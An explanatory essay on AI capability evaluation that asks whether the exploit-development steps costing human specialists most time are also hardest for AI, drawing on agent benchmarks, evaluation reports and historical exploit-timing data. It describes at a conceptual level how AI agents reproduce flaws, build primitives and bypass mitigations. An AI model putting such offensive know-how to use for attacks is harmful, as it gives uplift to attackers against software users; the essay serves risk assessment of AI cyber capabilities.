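# Whether the steps of exploit development that cost humans the most are also the hardest for AI

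## The steps of exploit development and what a human-cost weight is

Exploit development is the work of turning a flaw in software (a *vulnerability*) into a program (an *exploit*) that gains access or control the software should not give. Attackers write exploits to break into systems, and defenders write them to find out how serious a flaw is and which patches matter most. The work is still difficult for human specialists after decades of research, but AI models now do a good part of it. They work as *agents*, which means the model runs in a loop where it uses ordinary software tools, reads the results and decides what to try next.

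People who assess AI models want to know how much *uplift* the models give an attacker, meaning the gain in success, speed or cost over working without AI. Exploit development has several steps, which take human specialists very different amounts of time. Assessors may therefore want to give more weight to the steps that take longest. Whether that is sound depends largely on whether those steps are also the hardest for AI.

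### One flaw, from report to exploit

In an invented example, a phone app for viewing documents has a flaw in the code that draws pictures. The app doesn't check the size stated in each picture file, so a picture larger than its stated size spills into neighbouring memory. Flaws of this kind, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, are common.

Work on it starts with *triage*: deciding which reported flaws or crashes are real, reachable and worth pursuing. The app's maker may hold sixty crash reports, most of them duplicates, harmless, or in code that no outsider's document can reach. Triage produces a decision, not a program. It can also rule out most of the flaws considered. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) looked for flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that might also expose Android phones, and their screening cut 10,301 published flaws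 to 152 candidates.

*Reproduction* means writing an input that reliably triggers the known flaw. In this example, the input is a document that crashes the viewer every time someone opens it. The crash shows that the flaw is real, but so far the attacker can only crash the viewer.

The next task is to build a *primitive*, a limited and repeatable capability. Azad (2020), writing for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, defined it as "a capability granted during an exploit that is reasonably generic". In the document viewer, the developer might turn the uncontrolled spill into the ability to read or change a chosen piece of the app's memory. The developer can then plan the rest of the exploit in terms of reading and changing memory, mostly without having to think about pictures.

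Modern systems have *mitigations*, built-in defences that make an unpatched flaw harder to exploit. One of these, address randomisation, places a program's code and data at different positions in memory, typically each time the program starts. Exploits often have to refer to things in memory by their address. If those addresses are fixed in advance, the ones that were right on the attacker's machine will be wrong on the victim's, and the program will probably crash.

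A sandbox, by contrast, limits what a program can reach if an attacker takes it over. *Sandbox*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a highly controlled environment that gives an application only an essential set of permissions, usually without free access to files or the network. An attacker who controlled the document viewer still couldn't read the phone's messages. Some programs have a further sandbox inside them. V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, isolates part of its own memory, so that a corrupted object there gives no direct route to an arbitrary address outside that part (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026, *ExploitGym*). Getting an exploit past either kind of defence is called a *mitigation bypass*.

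The remaining step is *reliability work*, which means making the exploit succeed repeatedly on clean machines without debugging aids. Isosceles' *An Introduction to Exploit Reliability*, by the security researcher Ben Hawkes, defines reliability by the failure rate, so an exploit with 90% reliability fails one time in ten. That may hardly matter to an attacker with thousands of possible victims, but when there is a single target and perhaps a single chance, a crash can alert the target and lead to the discovery and repair of the flaw. Hawkes adds that there is good public material on finding flaws and building a first working exploit, but very little on turning that exploit into a dependable product, because people do that work mostly in secret. Its human cost is therefore hard to find out.

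These five steps are a convention, and researchers divide the work differently. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), which models its stages on how human experts work, has three: understanding and reproducing the flaw, discovering primitives, and chaining them into a complete attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) breaks the same path into 16 separately checked capabilities. The steps also overlap in practice. Reading an address from the viewer's memory is a primitive, but it may also defeat randomisation, so a specialist could record the same afternoon's work under either step. A claim that one step is "the most expensive" therefore depends partly on how the steps are divided.

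### The human-cost weight

A specialist who kept a time sheet for the document viewer might have ended up with figures like these. The hours are invented.

| Step | What exists at the end of it | Specialist hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | A decision to pursue this flaw | 4 | 5% |
| Reproduction | A document that always triggers the flaw | 8 | 10% |
| Primitive construction | Power to read or change chosen memory | 24 | 30% |
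| Mitigation bypass | The same power put to use despite the defences | 28 | 35% |
| Reliability work | An exploit that works repeatedly on clean phones | 16 | 20% |
| Total | | 80 | 100% |

The last column is the project's *cost profile*, the share of total time or money that each step takes. These shares become *human-cost weights* when an evaluator uses them to assess AI. For example, a model that completes triage and reproduction and then gets stuck has finished two of the five steps, which is 40% by simple counting but 15% by human-cost weight.

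Evaluators need a rule for weighting the steps because a single score for the finished exploit loses too much information. Yan points out in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that one model may score zero after finding and reproducing the flaw, while another scores zero without ever having found it. Partial credit for each step would separate the two models, but evaluators then have to combine the step scores. Equal credit would count four hours of reading crash reports the same as 28 hours spent on the defences.

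Human cost looks like an objective basis for weighting the steps, because it is measured in hours or money and does not require guessing at AI's abilities. It also fits a plausible account of the danger. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main risk from advanced AI in cyberattacks is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. Those stages limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. The framework therefore focuses testing on these bottlenecks and aims to produce a "cost differential score" for each model.

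These cost weights are less objective than they look, though. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on records of real attacks, but they also asked experts to estimate the relative costs of the phases in past cases, and they concede that quantifying these costs is subjective and depends on context. Their phases also cover a whole cyberattack, from scouting the target to stealing the data, and exploit development is only part of it.

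Steps can also be combined by their probabilities of success instead of by human cost. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks in which the steps have estimated probabilities of success and the attack succeeds only if the attacker completes all of them. A step with a small human-cost weight can then matter a great deal. Suppose that, in the table above, an AI model succeeds at triage 10% of the time and at each later step 95% of the time, given that it completed the earlier ones. Its average score under human-cost weights is 91%, but its chance of completing all five steps without help is about 8%.

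A human-cost weight shows how much specialist labour an attacker would save if AI did a step as well as the specialists do. It is a guide to what AI finds difficult only if we assume *transfer*, meaning that steps that take humans a lot of labour are also hard for AI. This assumption has respectable precedents. *SoK*, a survey of kernel exploitation, describes turning a bug into an exploit as hard to automate and heavy in skilled labour, and for that reason treats the step as expensive and intrinsically complex. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the fastest human team's time on a security challenge as a concrete measure of its difficulty, and notes that models rarely solve a challenge that took humans longer without also solving the quicker ones. This is real evidence for transfer across whole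 challenges, but it doesn't show whether the part of a challenge that is slow for a human is also slow for a model.

### Three meanings of "hardest for AI"

Testing transfer requires a fixed definition of "hardest", and at least three are in use. The hardest step may be the one with the lowest success rate, the one that takes the largest share of the AI's spending or running time, or the one where the AI most needs a human to intervene. In Shehada and Qian's Android project, these are not all the same step.

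The project covered *n-days*, which are publicly known vulnerabilities that usually have a patch to study. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use an ordinary Android app to reproduce each of the 152 candidates, then tried to build an exploit from each one it reproduced.

Reproduction was the hardest step by success rate. The agent reproduced 38 of 152 vulnerabilities (25%) and produced verified exploits for 17 of those 38 (45%). But most of the reproduction failures are weak evidence about the agent's skill, because over 60% were due to permissions that an ordinary app lacks and roughly another 20% to features disabled in the Android kernel. Stricter triage would have removed many of these vulnerabilities as unreachable and raised the success rate without any change in the model.

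Judged by cost, exploit building appears to be the hardest step for AI. Exploit building here covers primitives, mitigation bypass and the first check on a clean machine. It accounted for about 92% of the $28,770 that the researchers spent on model use up to that check, while reproduction accounted for about 4%. The 92% share needs careful interpretation because roughly three quarters of the exploit-building money was spent on the 21 flaws that never yielded a verified exploit. The researchers also stopped each run at $1,250, and a different limit would have changed the share.

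Human help was most necessary at a third step, the move from virtual phones to real ones. A person had to reinstall old firmware on the devices and recover them between tests, so the researchers tried only nine of the 17 exploits on hardware. The agent succeeded in 12 of 14 trials there, a better rate than in reproduction or exploit building, but it could not physically handle the phones. An evaluator who counts human interventions should record whether the human supplied expertise or only physical help.

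A study can correctly report that reproduction, exploit building or work on real phones was "hardest for AI" in the same project, depending on what "hardest" means. The human-cost weight is most similar to defining "hardest" by cost, since both are shares of a total. Evaluators who worry about what AI can do unaided usually care more about success rates and how much human help the AI received.

### The hypothesis of uneven strengths

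Many people expect AI in exploit development to be quick at reading code and at triage, but weak at long debugging and at handling a live environment, meaning a real target where a wrong move has consequences. If they are right, human-cost weights would rank the steps roughly by their difficulty for AI, because in the invented time sheet, steps that are mostly reading take much less time than steps that are mostly trial, failure and repair.

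The expectation is a hypothesis that grew out of experience with earlier models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from February 2026, states it most clearly. The report tested models on security challenges and found that they rapidly solved tasks of low to medium complexity but consistently failed at tasks that needed long planning or the reconstruction of a complex program. The models tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, and they did not debug or change their approach after an error.

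Rodriguez and colleagues had seen something similar in an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. It made small command errors, which were especially damaging in tasks with many steps, and it got stuck trying minor variations in loops. It succeeded 6.25% of the time on tasks that involved developing exploits and handling mitigations, but the test allowed only 30 commands per challenge, which leaves little room for long debugging. It also scored 40% on tasks such as evading detection, which suggests that it was not generally weak in live environments, although these environments were simulated.

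Triage, which means deciding which flaws are real, should be considered separately from reading code to find them. According to Nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, people used the systems of 2025 mainly to read a file and write up its bugs. This sometimes worked very well, but it mostly produced reports that nobody could turn into a working demonstration, and these flooded the programmes that pay for bug reports. The models of that time read code quickly but were often bad at triage. Nebelwelt attributes the later improvement to agents that run their own attempts and learn from the feedback.

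The claim that AI cannot sustain a long effort is also out of date, because the successful runs in Shehada and Qian took a median of 14.3 agent-hours from the start of reproduction to a verified exploit. Long debugging may still be the step where AI performs worst, or where it falls furthest behind a human specialist.

For live environments, the case rests more on reasoning than on measurement. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan argues that exploit building suits AI because an agent can search for a solution offline, on a copy of the target, and check the result automatically. Inside a victim's network, a single wrong action may end the attempt, and Heelan grants that exploit-building experiments reveal less about such work. Most of the steps in the table are offline work. Only reliability work prepares for live use. The developer can rehearse on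 clean machines as often as the budget allows, but the finished exploit may get only one attempt at the real target.

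## Why AI and human difficulty might match or differ, and what a mismatch does to an estimate

Transfer, the assumption that steps that take humans a long time are also hard for AI, is more plausible for some steps than for others. It depends on why a step takes so long, which a time sheet doesn't record. Suppose one specialist spends 28 hours learning how an unfamiliar image library arranges its memory, while another spends 28 hours testing a nearly finished exploit on a phone that needs restarting after every failure. An AI model that already knows the library may do the learning in minutes, but it would wait for the phone as long as a person does.

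### Difficulties that humans and AI share

Each step in exploit development mostly builds on the one before. A wrong conclusion about the flaw spoils the primitive, and a weak primitive spoils the bypass, so the chance of finishing falls with every added step. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, five steps in a row succeed 77% of the time and thirty only 21%. The same arithmetic applies to people and machines, and it underlies models of long tasks that assume a constant failure rate. Tasks that take humans longer tend to have more steps, so a long human time is some evidence that AI will fail.

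Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested a single skill, such as developing an exploit for a known flaw, but none of 13 newer challenges that simulated whole attacks. In those, it might have to scout a network, break in, explore further and then break in again. The evaluators allowed 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution, so the zero is unlikely to be bad luck.

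The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the newer challenges were also meant to be harder and more realistic. The limit didn't last either. About seven months later, Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs on the benchmark that includes the newer challenges, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

AI models also need more tokens, the fragments of text they read and write, for longer tasks, according to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. One of its simulated networks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through, and no model managed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose log-linearly with the amount of computation allowed, so each tenfold increase produced about the same improvement. Further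 progress along a chain therefore takes increasing amounts of computation.

This is good evidence for transfer if "hardest" means needing the most resources. It is weaker evidence if "hardest" means least likely to succeed, since the researchers saw no plateau. As AISI points out, a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. Running out of budget may then cause a model to fail at exactly the tasks that take humans longest.

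Scarce feedback also makes exploit development harder for both people and AI. If an exploit crashes the target and leaves no trace, the developer has no evidence for choosing between several possible explanations, and reading faster doesn't help much. Unpredictable systems make this worse. When a program arranges its memory differently on every run, the developer can learn little from one success about how reliable the exploit is.

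A developer who wants to be 95% confident that an exploit fails less than once in a hundred runs needs 299 runs without a failure. At five minutes a run on a single phone, that takes about 25 hours, whether a person or an AI wrote the exploit. More phones would shorten the wait in either case. A human specialist doesn't have to watch the runs, so these hours may not be counted as labour, even though they may make up most of the elapsed time.

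### Costs that fall mainly on people

Specialists spend much of their time learning things that have no other use. Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, recalls that elite exploit developers once had to master the inner workings of font software. They did this because font code handled data from outsiders and gave them the control they needed for reliable exploits, not out of any special interest in fonts. Few people would put in that effort for an unglamorous target, so many programs were safe largely because few experts had studied them.

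AI models absorb much of this knowledge in training, including the documented classes of flaw that exploit developers rely on. Ptacek, who worked in the field for 15 years, estimates that computer science takes up only about a fifth of a researcher's working time. He compares the other four fifths to solving huge, slow jigsaw puzzles, and argues that AI can now solve them. His split is an impression, but if it is roughly right, the work that takes humans the most time suits AI well, which is the opposite of what transfer predicts.

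Human patience is also limited, and some defences depend on that. Nebelwelt argues that agents make tedious mitigations useless, because an agent can keep improving an exploit on its own until it works. A defence that forces an attacker to make a hundred tedious fixes to an exploit might double a specialist's hours but barely slow an agent.

Ptacek quotes a friend at a large software vendor who thinks layered defences will keep exploits difficult to build even after AI has made flaws easy to find. Ptacek answers that, to an agent, several layers are the same problem repeated. But a repeated problem can still be hard to get through. An agent with a 70% chance of getting past each of four layers gets past all four only 24% of the time. If it can tell when it has failed and can make up to three independent attempts at each layer, it gets past all four 90% of the time. Who is right therefore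 depends a good deal on whether the agent can check each layer separately and try again.

AI's clearest advantage is that it can try many times. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. An attacker could in principle hire twenty specialists to do the same, but would rarely be able to find them or want to pay them.

Ptacek describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a model search a project for flaws once from each source file, then used fresh runs to check the reports. Almost all the reports that passed this check were real flaws. Starting from different files sent the attempts down different paths, which mattered because twenty attempts that all make the same mistake are little more useful than one. Carlini was looking for flaws rather than building exploits, but being able to repeat attempts with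 little effort helps in the same way wherever a program can check the result.

The best vulnerability researcher Ptacek knows agrees that agents will produce working exploits for almost everything, but regards these exploits as variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been written down, so they can't be in a model's training data. On this view, human difficulty may predict AI difficulty at the very top of the field, where steps are slow for people because nobody has published how to do them.

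*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, wrote an exploit for an old flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. The exploit worked almost every time, whereas publicly known ones for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee, who helped create the ExploitBench benchmark, had once discussed the plan the model used with the developer of an earlier exploit, but they quickly dropped it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique.

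The case also makes profiles of human effort harder to use. The human experts had avoided a complicated route, and the exploits they built instead were less dependable. An AI that takes the complicated route may do more work on the primitive and less on reliability. A profile of human effort covers only the route that humans chose, and they chose it partly because their time was expensive.

Triage may change in a similar way. Specialists usually decide whether a flaw is worth pursuing before they build an exploit, because building one takes so long. When exploits are quick to build, they can serve as the test. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview reports fewer false flaws partly because it is so good at producing exploits, which help to show whether a suspected flaw is real. Earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and Mythos Preview clearly improved on them in exploit development.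 A model's relative strengths can therefore change from one generation to the next while the time each step takes humans stays the same.

### Exploit development as a search

Heelan offers a way to decide which of these considerations should prevail. He calls a task "industrialised" when an organisation's output is limited by the number of tokens it can use rather than the number of specialists it employs. For a task to reach that point, he says, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help. It needs a suitable environment, suitable tools and enough basic ability to learn from its results. It must also have an accurate, fast and automatic way to check whether a solution works.

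Heelan thinks exploit development meets both conditions unusually well. An exploit lets its user do something the software should forbid, so a test program can run the exploit and check whether that happened, without anyone having to read the code or judge its quality. For example, if a program that normally can't write files has written one, the exploit works.

In early 2026 Heelan tested this on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, using a flaw that was not yet public. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to build exploits in six scenarios with different defences and goals, and they produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 all but two, mostly in under an hour per challenge and for modest sums. The hardest challenge required writing a file despite address randomisation, a sandbox and several other defences, and took GPT-5.2 just over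 three hours. As the challenges got harder, Heelan could keep getting solutions by spending more tokens, and reached the budget limit before finding the limit of the models' ability.

Heelan acknowledges two limits of the experiment. QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in major browsers, so the search was much easier than it would be in those engines. The agents also used known gaps in the defences, as human developers usually do, rather than discovering general ways to defeat them. The first limit matters less now that Mythos Preview has built working exploits for V8. The second still matters for a defence with no known gap, where an agent would need a new idea before repeated attempts could help.

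Heelan's two conditions don't depend on how long a step takes a person, so they are useful for judging whether human difficulty carries over to AI. Three of the five steps in exploit development (reproduction, primitive construction and mitigation bypass) have quick automatic checks, so AI should do well at them even where humans are slow. A triage decision is hard to check unless the agent goes on to build something. Reliability work can be checked accurately but slowly, because the check takes many runs on clean machines. If this reasoning is right, mitigation bypass could take a specialist the longest of the five steps and still be easier for AI than reliability work.

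Live operations are different again, because one mistake can end the attempt. There is little public evidence on such work, so Heelan suggests watching, as an indirect sign, whether AI can replace the engineers who keep large online services running. They too can make mistakes that can't be undone, such as deleting the main database. If companies succeed in selling agents that do this job using general-purpose models, the same models can probably do more of an intruder's work. When the essay was written, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the engineers' job.

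### Two uses of the human-cost weight

If someone has measured how much time AI saves on each step, an evaluator can add up those savings using weights based on how much effort each step takes humans. Without such measurements, the evaluator may use the same weights to guess where AI will be weak. Only this second use assumes that the steps hardest for humans are also hardest for AI.

For adding up savings, let *w* be a step's share of human time and *s* the speed-up that AI gives on that step, so that *s* = 10 means the step takes a tenth as long. Each step then takes *w*/*s* of the original total time, and the speed-up for the whole project is

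total speed-up = 1 / Σ(*w*/*s*),

where Σ means adding up over all the steps. Computer scientists know this sum as Amdahl's law. Human time is the correct weight here because a tenfold speed-up on a hundred-hour step really does save more than one on a ten-hour step. It makes no difference whether AI finds the long step hard, because the measured *s* already contains that information.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that *s* accounts for the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its work. If the AI fails at a step and a specialist does it instead, *s* is 1, or a little less once the failed attempt is counted. The result is exact if someone has measured both the weights and the speed-ups on the same project. It is an estimate if they come from different projects, for example if the weights come from browser exploits and the speed-ups from a target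 as small as QuickJS.

The formula also shows that the overall speedup is limited if AI excels at only part of the job. On Ptacek's rough split, an AI that solved the jigsaw puzzles instantly but gave no help with the other 20% would make the whole job only five times faster.

#### What happens when the prediction is wrong

In an example with invented figures, a specialist needs 200 hours to develop an exploit and spends half of them on mitigation bypass. AI speeds up every step except reliability work, where it makes no difference. An evaluator who has not measured this assumes that the step that takes humans longest is also the hardest for AI, and so expects AI to be ten times faster at every step except mitigation bypass.

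| Step | Human hours | Weight | True speed-up | True hours with AI | Speed-up assumed from transfer | Predicted hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and reproduction | 20 | 10% | 20 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Primitives | 40 | 20% | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Mitigation bypass | 100 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Reliability work | 40 | 20% | 1 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 100% | | 55 | | 110 |

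AI makes the project 3.6 times faster, but the evaluator predicts a speedup of only 1.8 times. Only one hour of the error comes from underrating AI at triage and reproduction. The rest comes from expecting AI to be weak at bypass when it is actually weak at reliability work.

This kind of error biases the estimate in one direction. Suppose an evaluator knows that AI speeds up three of the four steps tenfold and doesn't help with the other, but doesn't know which step that is. If it is triage and reproduction, the whole project becomes 5.3 times faster. If it is either of the 40-hour steps, the project becomes 3.6 times faster, and if it is bypass, 1.8 times. For any given set of speed-ups, the overall speed-up is lowest when the smallest one falls on the longest step, the next smallest on the next longest, and so on.

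Perfect transfer implies exactly that arrangement. An evaluator who has the right speed-ups but assigns them to steps by assuming transfer can therefore underestimate the total time saved but never overestimate it. Underestimating is the worse error when setting a safety limit.

An evaluator can also overestimate the overall speed-up by averaging the true speed-ups for the steps, weighted by each step's share of human hours. That average is 9.2, because the large speed-ups dominate it. The formula gives 3.6, because the 40 hours of reliability work remain however fast the other steps become. Those hours are 20% of the human project but 73% of the project with AI. Doubling AI's speed at reliability work would now save twenty hours, compared with five for bypass.

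#### Google DeepMind's cost estimates

To get weights of this kind for their framework, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and recruited ten offensive security experts from Google. The experts estimated how many days each phase of an attack would take a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI. At least two experts considered each attack. They either compared separate estimates or had one expert comment on the other's. Rodriguez and colleagues then converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000.

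Weaponisation, the phase in which attackers prepare their malicious tools, accounted for an average of 36% of an attack's cost, and reconnaissance for 19%. Rodriguez and colleagues called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's cost, and weaponisation met that threshold in nine of the 13 attacks. Exploit development is only part of weaponisation, so the 36% can't be used as the weight for any step of exploit development.

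With so few cases, a single one can also change an average a lot. The final phase, in which attackers do what they came for, cost an average of $525,000, but $16,500 without SolarWinds. The experts also worked from detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done, so their estimates probably leave out much of the time needed to find a route that works. If AI's main strength is searching cheaply, the estimates may omit the work where it would help most.

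The weights describe where human resources go, without assuming that the same steps are hard for AI. The framework then uses separate tests to measure how much AI reduces the cost of each bottleneck. Google DeepMind made the same separation when evaluating Gemini 3 Pro, first asking experts what each phase of past attacks had cost and then estimating how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. For example, if AI automated 90% of weaponisation and nothing else, an attack with the average cost profile would still cost about 68% as much as before.

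The 10% threshold is more questionable, because the bottlenecks move once AI has made other phases cheaper. Suppose a phase accounts for 9% of human cost, just under the threshold. If AI makes everything else ten times cheaper but doesn't change the cost of this phase, the phase becomes about half of the remaining cost. An evaluator who had tested only the original bottlenecks would have no measurement for it. Concentrating tests on the expensive phases is still a sensible way to save effort, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also suggests that companies look for the bottlenecks where AI could help attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating their bottleneck analysis, which would help if the updates use costs with AI as well as without it.

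### When a high average hides a weak step

The time calculation works when a specialist can take over wherever the AI fails. For an AI working alone, as in the earlier example of weak triage, a weighted average can be far too optimistic.

In the same invented 200-hour project, the AI succeeds 90% of the time at each of triage with reproduction, primitives and bypass, but only 10% of the time at reliability work. Weighted by human hours, its average success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the steps succeed or fail independently, its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%.

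Real steps are unlikely to be independent. A flaw that yields a poor primitive will often yield an unreliable exploit too, so failures at different steps may occur in the same projects. Even so, 74% is too high. If all the success rates refer to the same set of projects, the AI can't complete the whole chain more often than it completes its worst step, which is 10% of the time here.

If an expert takes over reliability work and, we assume for simplicity, always succeeds, the chance of a finished exploit rises from 7% to 73%. That is close to the weighted average of 74% only by coincidence. If reliability work had taken half of the human hours instead of a fifth, the weighted average would have been 50%, but the chance of a finished exploit would still have been 73%.

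The expert also gains, because each exploit now takes 40 hours of expert labour instead of 200. With a good supply of flaws, and automatic checks to discard attempts that fail at earlier steps, one expert could finish five times as many exploits in a year. For a group with no such expert, the same AI produces a dependable exploit from about one flaw in fourteen. Anyone estimating uplift therefore has to specify who is using the AI, and especially whether those users can do the step the AI can't.

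More attempts can partly replace the expert. If the AI can make ten independent attempts at reliability work and check each on a test machine, its chance of at least one success at that step rises from 10% to 65%, and its chance of completing the project rises to 47%. Counting success this way is reasonable when the attacker can rehearse, but it is misleading for the final use of the exploit, where Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may have only one attempt.

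Evaluators' scoring rules often hide this difference. Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if any one of up to 200 attempts succeeded. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would pass such a test 87% of the time, but it would fail 99% of the time against a live target that allowed only one attempt.

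## Records of how long human exploit developers take

Weights based on human time can't be more accurate than the records of that time. Those records are sparse, and the largest public data set exists only because one private group let outside researchers go through its files.

### The RAND data

Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits from that group in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the American research institute RAND. They called the group BUSBY to hide its identity. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and used zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities with no public patch. Some of BUSBY's developers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products.

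Ablon and Bogart could work out the development time of 159 exploits, and the median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less and 71% took a month or less, but 10% took more than 90 days. The times ranged from one day to 955 days, so the median is a poor guide to how long any particular exploit took.

Ablon and Bogart measured from the point when BUSBY had found a vulnerability and judged it worth exploiting to the first reliable, fully working exploit, so their figure excludes much of the triage. Where the files gave no discovery date, they sometimes started from the date of a first rough demonstration, which excludes reproduction as well. They describe the stages of exploit development at length but had no dates between start and finish, so their data can't show how the 22 days divide between building primitives, bypassing mitigations and making the exploit reliable.

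These times are also in calendar days, so they can include months when a developer who got stuck put the exploit away until a customer wanted it. For files that gave only the month of discovery, Ablon and Bogart counted from the first of that month, which could add as many as 30 days, more than the median.

The two slowest exploits took roughly two years and two and a half years to develop, and Ablon and Bogart attribute the delay to reliability problems. One of them kept working in the lab but not in the field. Two cases out of 159 are too few to estimate how much time reliability work usually takes, but they suggest that it can sometimes take longer than any other step.

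BUSBY's files didn't include how long it took to find each flaw. Ablon and Bogart therefore asked six teams, companies and individuals for estimates, which ranged from two weeks to three months and averaged about a month. They added this average to the median development time, assumed a salary of $150,000 plus 40% in overheads, and estimated a labour cost of about $30,000 per exploit.

On those figures, finding the flaw takes 58% of the labour and building the exploit takes 42%. This is the only such split that can be calculated from the report's numbers, and it is a weak estimate because it combines an average from interviews with a median from files and treats calendar time as one person's uninterrupted work.

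### Accounts by specialists

First-hand accounts cover far fewer exploits but sometimes give more detail. Google Project Zero (2026) estimated the work behind an attack that could take over a Pixel 9 phone without any action by its owner. The attack used one flaw in Dolby's audio decoder and another in BigWave, a driver (software that operates a piece of hardware). The newer Pixel 10 doesn't have the BigWave driver, so Google Project Zero (2026) looked for a replacement flaw and found one in the phone's video driver.

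| Flaw | Preparation | Finding the flaw | Building the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby decoder, Pixel 9 | About 3 weeks | Under 2 days | 8 person-weeks |
| BigWave driver, Pixel 9 | About 4 weeks, to write an analysis tool | Under 1 day | 3 weeks, for a basic version |
| Video driver, Pixel 10 | None reported | 2 hours | Under 1 day |

The two driver flaws did the same job in the attack, but the BigWave flaw took three weeks to exploit and the Pixel 10 flaw took less than a day. The Pixel 10 flaw happened to give the developers almost complete control of the kernel's memory from the start, so they had hardly any primitive to build. An estimate of how long each step takes, based on the BigWave exploit, would have been badly wrong for the exploit that replaced it.

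The profile also depends on whether an evaluator counts preparation. If the four weeks spent on the analysis tool count towards the BigWave exploit, preparation and search took about 58% of the project; otherwise, search took at most 6%. Neither answer is clearly right, because such a tool can be reused. Google Project Zero also expects much of the time it spent finding the Dolby flaw to help with future research.

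Its most useful figures for weighting are estimates of how much longer the work would have taken if two defences on the Pixel 9 had worked as documented. The team thinks that restricting the requests the audio decoder could make to the operating system would have added at least a person-month to the eight person-weeks spent on the Dolby exploit. Effective address randomisation in the kernel would have added about six weeks to the three spent on BigWave. Getting past that defence, which in reality took no time, would then have taken up two thirds of the building time. The estimates are hypothetical, but they come from the people who did the rest of the work.

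A developer got a 2022 Linux kernel exploit working on a local machine within two days, then needed five more to make it work on the servers of kCTF, a Google programme that pays for successful attacks on Linux. If all five of those days count as reliability work, that step took 71% of the time.

But the original way of triggering the flaw didn't work on the servers, so the developer spent part of the five days finding another, and that work is closer to reproduction. Waiting for crashed servers to restart also took up some of that time. So even a day-by-day account doesn't divide neatly into steps.

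Other accounts give only a total time, which doesn't show how the time was divided among the steps. Sophos, a security company, quotes the Google researcher Ian Beer as saying he worked alone for six months to develop a way to compromise nearby iPhones. That is about eight times BUSBY's median.

### What prices measure

The market price of an exploit is not a reliable measure of how long it took to develop, because price depends on scarcity and demand as well as labour. According to Ablon and Bogart, most exploits sold to governments around 2016 cost $50,000 to $100,000, and some cost as much as $300,000, compared with their estimate of $30,000 for labour. They concluded that labour accounts for less than half of what the buyer pays. The FBI reportedly spent about $1 million on a way to unlock an iPhone, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that high demand drove up the price.

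The quoted prices are unreliable too. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that developers and brokers often exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them, hoping to influence the market. One firm said it charged three to five times the published prices of Zerodium, a company that buys and sells exploits.

Bounties, the rewards that software makers and others pay for reports of flaws, averaged roughly $300 to $650 on the main platforms in the same period. Buyers there often wanted only information about the flaw. The gap between a bounty and a government price reflects differences in buyers and flaws as well as the cost of the remaining steps. Many bounty programmes concentrate on websites, which need quite different work from a phone or an operating system.

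Some payments relate to a single step. Microsoft offered up to $100,000 for techniques that bypass its mitigations, and exploits that get past a mitigation or out of a sandbox generally earn more. Even these amounts reflect the result's value to the buyer. Microsoft could use a bypass technique to repair a defence that protects many programs, so it might pay $100,000 whether the technique took a week or a year to find.

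The kCTF exploit earned $91,337, or about $13,000 for each day of building it. That is roughly 16 times the daily labour cost in Ablon and Bogart's estimate. Google raised the programme's bounties within days of telling the developer about the award, although the work had not become any harder. The programme also paid extra for new techniques, and the developer considered this when choosing which ones to use. Bounties can therefore change how developers spend their time, by rewarding a more original route when a familiar one might be quicker.

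### What the records leave out

Published times come almost entirely from successful projects, because an unfinished exploit has no development time to report. In 14% of BUSBY's entries, the developers got only as far as a rough demonstration. In about half of these cases, they stopped because the exploit needed a capability or condition they didn't have. In the others, they already had enough exploits for the same software.

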